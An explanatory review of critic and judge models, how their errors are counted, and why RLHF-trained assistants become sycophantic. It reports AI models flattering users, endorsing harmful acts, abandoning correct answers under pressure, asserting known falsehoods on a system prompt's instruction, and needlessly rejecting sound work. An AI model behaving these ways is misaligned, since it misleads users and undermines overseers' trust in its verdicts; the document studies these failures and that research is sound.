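# Adversarial critique prompting and critic models for evaluating AI-generated reasoning

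## What critics and judges do, and how their errors are counted

Adversarial critique prompting means asking a language model to find what is wrong with a piece of work, rather than just to assess it. Critic models are language models whose main job is to do this. For example, suppose the owner of twenty bakeries wants to know whether a discount raises sales, and plans to offer it everywhere in December and compare that month's sales with November's. One assistant praises the plan as clear and easy to measure, which teaches the owner nothing. Another points out that sales rise every December even without a discount, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the discount from the usual seasonal increase.

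A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write replies, code or proofs. Developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or score the model's answers, a second model learns to predict those scores, and more training makes the language model more likely to give answers that would score highly. This method is useful because people can usually evaluate an answer faster than they can write an ideal one, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. It is also limited by the raters' judgment. A rater who overlooks the December problem will reward the first assistant, and so will a rater who simply enjoys agreement. Rewarding agreement is one cause of sycophancy, in which a model fits its answer to what the user seems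 to want instead of to the evidence.

### The critique loop

Systems that use criticism divide the work into four jobs. The generator produces the answer, code or document. The critic reads it and writes what is wrong with it. The judge gives a verdict, a score or a choice between candidates. The reviser, which is very often the generator again, writes a new version in response to the objections. One model can do all four jobs with different prompts.

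Suppose a generator wrote the bakery plan. The critic objects that December sales rise anyway and that the plan ignores sales tax. The judge upholds the first objection and rejects the second, because the tax applies equally in both months. The reviser then changes the plan so that ten randomly chosen bakeries offer the discount in December and the other ten do not. The critic reviews the new draft, and the loop continues until the critic finds no more problems or the budget runs out.

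Current systems for research mathematics run this loop on proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes Rethlas, in which a generation agent writes a file of lemmas that ends in the main theorem. A verification agent returns a list of critical errors, a list of gaps and some hints for repair, and the cycle repeats until both lists are empty. The generator keeps its memory of dead ends and partial progress, but each submission goes to a verifier with a fresh context, which receives only the proof and its references. The verifier is both critic and judge. Google's Aletheia agent has a separate reviser, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), and it solved six of the ten research problems in the FirstProof benchmark.

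When a loop revises a draft until a judge accepts it, a modest error rate per reading can become a large one per loop. If a judge accepts a faulty draft one time in ten, the reviser never fixes the fault, and the rounds are independent, the chance that the judge has accepted the faulty draft by the seventh round is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Real rounds are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

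Early work on the critique-and-revise loop used models that are now long out of date. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to answer a question, say whether an answer had a flaw, write the critique, judge whether a critique was valid, and revise. In one of their examples the answer set a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game, and the revision moved the kingdom into Minecraft. People who checked summaries with the help of such critiques found about 50% more to criticise. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used no training. A single model drafted, commented on its own draft and rewrote it, up to four times, with the earlier drafts and comments kept in the prompt. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, and with GPT-4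 the preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4% to 74.6%. In mathematics GPT-4 barely improved, from 92.9% to 93.1%. The problem was the feedback, as ChatGPT's comment on the mathematics was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reruns Self-Refine with generic feedback prompts, on the grounds that task-specific ones can inflate the results.

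### Counting the errors

A useful score for a critic has to count both its wrong objections and the errors it misses. A critic that approves of nearly everything makes very few wrong objections, so it would rank near the top if only those were counted. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found the opposite failure when it tested models on bibliography entries, some genuine and some corrupted or invented. Several small open-weight models flagged more than 95% of all entries. They caught almost every fake, but their verdicts did not help distinguish fakes from genuine entries.

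Counting a critic's errors requires work whose quality the experimenter already knows, such as programs with planted bugs. Each piece is sound or faulty, and the critic accepts or rejects it. If a critic writes comments instead of giving a verdict, an objection that calls for a change counts as a rejection.

| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound work** | correct acceptance | false rejection |
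| **Faulty work** | false acceptance | detection |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of faulty work that the critic rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty work that it accepts, so these two rates add up to 100%. The false rejection rate is the share of sound work that it rejects. Each of these three rates is calculated from a single row of the table. Precision, the share of the critic's objections that are right, is calculated from the right-hand column.

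Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, filled in such a table for more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program. They asked models whether the code met the written requirement, without letting them run it. On one of the three task sets, when asked a bare yes-or-no question, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o accepted only 19 buggy programs but rejected 184 correct ones. Its detection rate was 96.3%, but its false rejection rate was 35.9%. Half the programs in the set were buggy, so about 73% of its rejections were right.

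Other critics err in the other direction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier errors, describes a language model that accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. It finds that model-based verifiers generally lean towards accepting answers, but it also describes a specialised mathematics model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Whether a model is too lenient or too harsh seems to depend on the model and the task.

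Each rate also averages over different kinds of fault. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested models on legal citations, and they caught nearly every citation of the wrong case. On the hardest examples, where the case was right but the page was wrong, they caught between 36.5% and 60.6% on one of the two document sets. Higher detection came with more false rejections, in one instance about a third of all valid citations.

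In the table, rejecting a buggy program counts as a detection even if the critic objects to a correct line. Jin and Chen therefore checked separately whether the critic's explanation matched the planted bug. McAleese and colleagues likewise had raters score whether a critique caught a specific bug chosen in advance.

The meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" depend on what a test is supposed to find, and two 2026 works on models checking code use the terms in opposite ways. Jin and Chen treat the test as a search for correct work, so acceptance is the positive result and a rejected correct program is a false negative. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* treats it as a search for faults, so rejection is the positive result and the same mistake is a false positive. It reports that one model raised false positives on 47% of correct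 database queries and two others on none, though there were only 15 queries.

Papers throughout the field are split in this way. In *Checking the Checkers*, a "false positive" is a wrong answer that was accepted, while for Kim and colleagues it is a genuine citation that a model flagged. The meaning of precision also varies. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), it is the share of *accepted* answers that are right. Two papers that each report a "false positive rate of 15%" may therefore be measuring opposite errors. To avoid this confusion, every figure from here on uses the plain names in the table, whatever its source calls it.

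### The same critic on better work

A critic's precision depends partly on how much of the work it reviews is faulty. Suppose a critic detects 90% of faults, rejects 15% of sound work, and reviews 100 answers. If 10 answers are faulty, it raises on average 9 correct objections and 13.5 wrong ones against the 90 sound answers, so its precision is 9 out of 22.5, or 40%. If 50 are faulty, it raises on average 45 correct objections and 7.5 wrong ones, and its precision is 86%.

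| Faulty answers in 100 | Right objections | Wrong objections | Precision | Accepted answers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 7.5 | 86% | 89% |
| 10 | 9 | 13.5 | 40% | 99% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 14.7 | 11% | 99.8% |

The critic is the same in every row, but the generator improves. As a result, the critic's objections become less trustworthy and its acceptances become more so, mostly because the generator is right more often.

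The general formula, with *p* for the share of faulty work, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false rejection rate, is

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The probability that an objection is right is easier to work out as odds. Those odds equal the odds that the work was faulty multiplied by *d*/*f*, the detection rate divided by the false rejection rate. For the invented critic, *d*/*f* is 6. If 10 answers in 100 are faulty, the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the odds that an objection is right are 6 to 9, or a 40% chance. Halving the false rejection rate would double *d*/*f* to 12, while raising detection from 90% to 100% would lift it only to 6.7.

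Real critics perform similarly to the invented one. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 detected 90.6% of bad citations and flagged 15.4% of valid ones. By their calculation, its precision is 71.6% when 30% of citations are bad, 39.5% when 10% are bad, and 10.7% when 2% are bad, their estimate of a realistic rate for a conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected fewer than half of the bad citations but flagged only 5.0% of valid ones, so its precision at the 2% rate is higher, at 16.3%. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected slightly more bad citations than Opus but flagged 70.2% of valid ones, so at the 2% rate about 1 in 39 of its flags would be right.

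Low precision has already done damage in practice. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, permanently closed their programme of rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, as *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) recounts. OpenAI designed its own code reviewer with this in mind. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted somewhat lower detection in exchange for fewer false alarms, since developers stop using a noisy tool. They want comments that maximise

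P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The time an average objection saves falls quickly as precision drops. Suppose, for illustration, that catching a fault saves 60 minutes, checking any objection takes 10, and a wrong objection wastes another 20. The average objection then saves about 39 minutes at 86% precision and 2 minutes at 40%, but loses about 21 minutes at 11%. In use at OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That rate is at best a loose guide to precision, because people ignore some correct comments and act on some needless ones.

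The invented example is optimistic in holding detection at 90% however good the generator becomes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check each other's solutions. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, detected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators tend to contradict themselves, whereas a strong generator that misses a case early on carries the mistake through an otherwise coherent argument, which the checker accepts. False rejections also fell a little with stronger generators, so precision need not drop as far as the detection figures suggest.

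Calibration may explain part of this. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studied 19 reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. Wrong answers from a stronger generator passed a fixed threshold more often, but the difference disappeared when the threshold was reset for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The models in *Variation in Verification* give only a verdict of correct or incorrect, so they have no threshold to reset. Both kinds of critic have to be measured again whenever the generator or the critic changes. On Kim and colleagues' benchmark, the false rejection rate of Claude Opus 4.7 was 7.2% in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, under the same model name.

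## Why assistants agree with users, and when they should not

### From ratings to agreement

RLHF can produce an assistant that praises the bakery owner's December plan even if nobody involved wants flattery. When raters can't easily check the facts, a reply that matches what they already think tends to look better informed, so they pick it more often. The reward model learns to predict their picks and is trained on no other information about which reply was right, so it scores agreement higher. Training the assistant towards high scores then makes it agree more.

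A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the assistant. In the usual mathematical idealisation of RLHF, the difference in reward between two replies, Δ*r*, is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first to the second. Training then multiplies the odds that the assistant gives the first reply by

e^(Δ*r*/β),

where β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Suppose raters prefer praise to an equally sound criticism 55% of the time, so that Δ*r* is ln(55/45), or about 0.2, and suppose the assistant starts out praising half of all plans. If β is 0.1, the odds of praise rise about 7.4-fold and the trained assistant praises 88% of plans. If β is 0.05, it praises 98%. Real replies differ in many ways at once and real training stops short of this ideal, so the numbers only illustrate the direction. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026)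 proves a more general condition: training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the high-reward replies that the original model would write. Raters could therefore be neutral on average and still produce a sycophantic assistant, as long as the top-scoring replies lean towards the user.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the classic evidence that ratings favour agreement. The study took comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants, described the replies by a set of features, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the raters had chosen. With other features held equal, raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs and biases, and this match was consistently among the best predictors of their choice. Raters also favoured truthful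 replies, so the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, reexamined Anthropic's comparisons alongside two other collections. A language model graded each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In the Anthropic data, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply was preferred about 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries, it was preferred about 52% of the time.

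Much of that advantage came from cases where the user deserved agreement, such as correct factual claims. The datasets differed when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This weakens the explanation that models learn to flatter because people like flattery. The alternative explanation describes a problem that is harder to fix. If most users in a dataset are right, raters have good reasons to reward agreement, but the model may still learn to agree in general.

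Developers use language models as well as human raters to score replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. They trained a small Llama model on criteria that either stressed each value or played it down. Stressing the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points relative to playing them down. The experiment shows a possible cause but not how common it is, because the team chose these values to produce the effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

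The largest effect in their work arises after training. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Even a conversation from a different persona raised it, while a long analytical text lowered it slightly. An assistant that remembers its users may therefore agree with them more than it would in a laboratory test without memory.

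Whatever their training rewarded, assistants seem to agree with users more because they give too much weight to claims in the prompt than because they are seeking approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They added a user's wrong belief to a multiple-choice question and told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The wrong belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both cases. The same claim also shifted answers when it came from someone else, and it had a far larger effect when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user.

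### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public case of a sycophantic product is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable replies, so the new signal probably amplified the shift. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much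 the new signal contributed is unknown.

The checks before launch failed for a related reason. The standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new model, but measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to detect sycophancy, and no test in the launch process tracked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good results and launched. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's explanation from a few days earlier, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

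### What affirmation does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that people don't discount flattery, so it matters more than it would if they did. The team first measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta affirmed users. The models included GPT-4o, so the rates describe an older generation.

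The study's headline figure is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which is almost certainly a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On general advice questions, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48 percentage points more, or about 87%. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at only 58%. The Decoder reports a range from 38 points above the human rate for the least affirming model to 55 for the most. According to the news report from Stanford (2026), the 49% covers these questions and a set of Reddit posts, where the gap was 51 points.

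The Reddit posts came from a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts where the community had ruled against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. A popular human answer, which Fortune (2026) quotes, was that the park has no bins because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. A third set contained statements describing harmful acts, such as lying to an employer or forging a signature, and the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

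These rates exclude replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions counted. The score of a model that usually presents both sides is therefore based on the minority of replies in which it took a side.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves as the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who were endorsed felt more in the right than those who were criticised, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or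 otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who were criticised.

The first experiment varied tone separately from content, making some replies warm and human-like and others flat and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Labeling a reply as coming from an AI instead of a person didn't weaken its influence either, although people trusted replies labeled as AI less. Tone may still matter when developers train a model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues that found training models to be warm could make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

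People also preferred the replies that misled them. They rated affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality, reported 6–9% more trust in the model, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. They often described the affirming model as "objective" or "fair". A developer who trains a model on ratings like these will make it more affirming, as OpenAI did.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral group, so they can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. They also measured intentions after a single exchange. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gave some reason to think an apology was due, but the real conflicts came with no such verdict, so some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

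### The price of disagreeing more

An obvious remedy for assistants that agree too much is to tell them to disagree more. Whether that helps depends on how often the assistant agrees with a user who is wrong and how often it opposes a user who is right (needless opposition). If the user's claim is the work under review, agreeing with a wrong claim is a false acceptance, and opposing a correct one is a false rejection.

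Suppose 100 users each make a claim, and 80 of them are right. The assistant agrees with 60% of the wrong users and disagrees with 5% of the right ones. Its developer then adds an instruction to challenge what users say, which makes the assistant disagree with an extra 25% of users in each group.

| | Original assistant | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees with a wrong user** | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
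| **Opposes a right user** | 4 of 80 (5%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| **Mistakes in total** | 16 | 31 |

A test that includes only wrong users would show a large improvement, from 60% to 35%, even though the assistant now makes nearly twice as many mistakes and is no better at telling right users from wrong ones.

The instruction prevents 5 wrong agreements but causes 20 needless objections, so it is still worth using if a wrong agreement does more than four times as much harm as a needless objection. That may be true for drug doses but probably isn't for restaurant recommendations. The result also depends on how often users are wrong. If 50 of 100 users were wrong, the same instruction would leave the average total number of mistakes unchanged at 32.5.

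Many tests measure only the first row. The Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used all came from people the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so a model that condemned everyone would have scored perfectly on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not count warranted agreement as sycophancy, but their test questions for models include no claims labelled valid. Their main measure also ignores cases in which a model attacks a correct claim.

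### Answers abandoned after "Are you sure?"

A common test of deference is to ask a model "Are you sure?" after it answers, without offering any argument, and check whether the answer changes. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the question changed 4–11% of answers, while an explicit false claim from the user changed 15–34%. OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 switched from a correct judgment to a false one in 18% of trials.

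Some changes are improvements, however. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both kinds on multiple-choice questions, using four small open models. After each answer the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model could write a reply before giving its final choice. If *a* is the share of first answers that were right, *k* the share of right answers that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, accuracy changes by

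(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

The challenge helps when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). A better model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. As in the invented example, the result depends on how often the user is wrong, which here means how often the user doubts a right answer.

The length of the reply mattered a great deal. When Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens (word pieces) per reply, it abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is within the noise. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 5.7 points. On 1,000 questions, that means losing about 90 right answers and correcting 147 wrong ones. A test that cut replies short would have made the model seem merely too ready to change its answers.

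The lost answers still matter, because uncertainty can't explain all of them. With full replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had given at least 90% probability.

Challenging models worked less well in other experiments. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under several kinds of pushback and corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. By Lee's rule, such pushback would help only a model that got fewer than about a quarter of its answers right. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges led models to abandon right answers to short factual questions but not to correct wrong ones. One plausible reason is that a model can redo a calculation or a chain of reasoning, but thinking longer cannot supply a fact it never learned.

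*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) supports part of that explanation. When pressed on arithmetic problems, one model recalculated and corrected itself, while another switched its answer without recalculating. The experiments also included a control that removed the user's objection and asked for the answer again, so that random changes didn't count as deference. Models that deferred to a user's stated opinion were generally not the ones that deferred when a user disputed their answer, so a single "sycophancy score" would hide the difference between the two behaviors.

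Shapira and colleagues differ from Lee on what counts as a good change of mind. They judge a revision by the evidence available at the time, so a model that drops its answer for no reason has made a mistake even if the new answer happens to be right. Lee judges a revision by its outcome. The two views are compatible if the model reworks the problem, because the new working supplies evidence that the user's doubt does not. They conflict only when a model switches answers without reworking the problem.

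### Less deference can mean less listening

The invented instruction made an assistant disagree with everyone a bit more. Real attempts to reduce sycophancy often do something similar. Shapira and colleagues measured how often a model changed its answer when the user contradicted it and when a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert, made the same claim. On half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the user or source gave the right one.

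Claude Opus 5 changed its answer 21% of the time for the user and 27% of the time for the trustworthy source, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus was hard to mislead but also hard to correct. Sonnet's 78% should not be read purely as sycophancy, since half of the user's claims were true.

Differences between models could have other explanations, such as one model being more confident in its answers, so the team also varied the instructions within each model. Prompts that warned against deferring to the user, without mentioning other sources, reduced the influence of both the user and those sources. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 among the four commercial models. In open models, the team removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy and left general ability largely intact, but it also made the models less responsive to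 corrections from reliable sources.

Lee found the same problem when adding a "keep your answer" signal to the internal activations of Qwen3-4B. When the model had no room to reason, the signal cut abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut corrections of wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. An ordinary instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect on either rate.

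Some methods do better. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that letting models reason before answering reduced sycophancy. Reasoning protected correct answers more than incorrect ones, as one would want, though models still abandoned some correct answers. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) trained models to reason more carefully when uncertain, then tested whether they would accept a user's correct suggestion on 1,000 wrongly answered questions. The trained Qwen model accepted 79.6% and the trained Mistral model 64.8%. Both did better than the other methods compared, but they still rejected about 20% and 35% of valid corrections, respectively.

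Sycophancy can accidentally make a model more accurate if the model updates too little on evidence. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' stated probabilities with those the evidence justified under Bayes' rule. When a model had already moved too far towards a claim, social pressure increased its error. When it had moved too little, the pressure usually brought it closer to the justified probability. Removing the pressure in the second case would make the model less sycophantic but also less accurate.

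Developers' own reports now show signs of the trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, but it also records a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This measure is useful, but it only partly captures needless opposition because it concerns tone more than whether the user was right. The improvement in sycophancy is relative to an older Sonnet, so it is consistent with the high rate of deference that Shapira and colleagues found.

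Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a different kind of deference. The two are configurations of one model, which was "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models". It complied more often when a system prompt (the standing instructions a business or developer gives a model) told it to assert something it knew to be false and judged to be low-harm. A model that resists its users can therefore still defer to whoever wrote its instructions.

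### When to challenge and when to support

Assistants have the most reason to challenge a user who is about to act on a mistake. People ask for advice partly to hear what they have missed, and an assistant that repeats their own view as an independent opinion can leave them worse off than no advice would. Cheng and colleagues also found in experiments that people can't be relied on to notice this. The bakery owner who hears that the plan is "clear and easy to measure" can't tell that a worse plan would have received the same praise.

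Still, much of what people tell an assistant is not a claim that could be wrong. Suppose the owner wants to keep one loss-making bakery open because it was her mother's. The assistant can say what the shop costs each year, and it should if she seems not to know. Whether the shop is worth that much to her is her decision, and arguing the point again after she has decided would be needless and irritating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly argue that a model should respect genuine preferences, acknowledge experiences, and correct only the claims that call for it.

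Emotional support is harder because people usually express feelings and claims together. Someone who writes "my sister ignored me all evening, she obviously hates me" reports an experience and draws a conclusion from it. An assistant can take the hurt seriously without endorsing the conclusion, and the GPT-4o update failed partly because it did not separate the two. The assistant has also heard only one side, so it has little basis for judging the sister and none for assuming that the user is at fault.

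Asking what the sister might have been thinking seems sensible, since Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. They also found that people often read "neutral" replies as quiet agreement, so an assistant that avoids taking sides may need to say so plainly.

Users' preference for supportive answers is a weaker argument for giving them than it seems, because participants rated the advice before living with the results, and many mistook agreement for objectivity. Still, adults are entitled to choose the kind of adviser they want. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the episode, that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

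Some people would choose much more opposition than assistants offer by default. Cai and colleagues (2024) have proposed AI that is antagonistic on purpose, much as groups have long appointed devil's advocates. Harshness is less objectionable when the user has asked for it, but the tone may add little. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people responded to whether the reply endorsed their behaviour, and warmth made no detectable difference. None of the replies were hostile, so the experiments don't show whether rudeness would help or would make people stop listening.

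Developers' written rules discourage sycophancy. OpenAI says its published Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, "explicitly discourages" it. OpenAI still released the April 2025 update because no launch test checked for sycophancy. Anthropic trains Claude towards the values in a published constitution, and its reports on new models track both flattery and excessive discouragement. Rules against sycophancy need tests for both errors, because otherwise a developer can satisfy them by making the assistant contrary.

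For a single factual claim, the earlier arithmetic gives a rough rule. An assistant should object when

*p* > *o* / (*o* + *m*),

where *p* is the probability that the user is wrong, *o* the harm of a needless objection and *m* the harm of leaving a mistake uncorrected. If a missed mistake is four times as harmful, objecting is worthwhile once the chance of a mistake passes 20%. If the two harms are equal, the chance has to pass 50%. A question costs the user less than a flat contradiction, so it is worth asking at a lower probability. "Do your sales usually rise in December?" would have been enough to rescue the bakery plan.

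## How the wording of a critique prompt changes the verdict

The bakery owner could use any of five common kinds of instruction to ask a critic about the December plan. Real prompts often combine them.

| Instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral assessment | "Is this plan sound?" |
| Find the flaws | "List everything that is wrong with this plan." |
| Harsh reviewer | "You are an extremely demanding reviewer. Assess this plan." |
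| Explain and fix | "Is this plan sound? If not, explain why and correct it." |
| Reason before verdict | "Work through the plan step by step, then say whether it is sound." |

An instruction to find flaws implies that there are some, so careful prompts also allow the critic to report none. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a system for reviewing code changes. Its reviewer prompt asks for bugs but adds "If the diff looks correct, say so." Another prompt then asks a critic to check whether every reported bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any.

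Any of these instructions might raise the detection rate. That would be an improvement if the critic had become better at telling sound work from faulty work, but it might just be rejecting more of both, like the hypothetical assistant that disagreed with an extra 25% of all users.

### Better or only stricter

Signal-detection theory separates these two possibilities. It models a critic as scoring each piece of work by how faulty it looks and rejecting everything above a threshold. Faulty work scores higher on average, but the scores overlap, so any threshold produces some errors. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the average scores of faulty and sound work, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. When c is zero, the critic favors neither verdict, and the more negative c is, the more readily the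 critic rejects work.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas. For a critic of possibly faulty work they become

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A critic that rejects 84% of faulty work and 16% of sound work has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. A critic that rejects 97.7% of faulty work and 50% of sound work also has a d′ of 2, but its c is −1. It misses far fewer faults, at the price of rejecting half of all the good work it sees.

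In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe models that became stricter with little change in their ability to tell sound recommendations from flawed ones. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, which always included the evidence of any error. The recommendations and reviews stayed the same, but the team varied an accompanying account of how another assistant had supposedly checked its answer. As the account grew more detailed, average accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. Discrimination stayed between 2.3 and 2.7, while c, the measure of strictness, went from −0.94 to −1.58 and false rejections rose from 39% to 60%. A reader who saw only the accuracy figures could have wrongly concluded that the models had become less able.

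Most of the shift came from three open-weight models, while two versions of Claude Opus shifted much less. The worst affected, Qwen3-Next-80B, reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one, so filtering by confidence would not have caught its mistakes. The experiment did not vary the instruction to the critic, but if the text around a piece of work can move the threshold this far, the wording of the instruction plausibly can too.

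### Asking for explanations and fixes

Jin and Chen varied the instruction. Their shortest prompt was the yes-or-no question described earlier. A longer prompt also asked for a brief explanation after the verdict. The full prompt asked for a verdict and, if it was "No", a specific justification and a corrected program. Five models reviewed the correct and buggy versions of every program. The rates for HumanEval, a standard set of 164 small Python tasks, are listed below, with false rejections first and false acceptances second.

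| Model | Verdict only | Verdict, then explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

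GPT-4o's verdicts changed most. Under the full prompt it accepted no buggy programs, down from 4, but it rejected 120 correct ones, up from 43. On MBPP, the largest of the three task sets, its false acceptances fell from 19 to almost none while its false rejections rose from 184 to 451, about 14 extra false rejections for each extra bug caught.

These experiments used equal numbers of correct and buggy programs. If only one program in ten were buggy and GPT-4o's HumanEval rates still held, about 29% of its objections would be correct with the bare question, and 13%, or about one in eight, with the full prompt.

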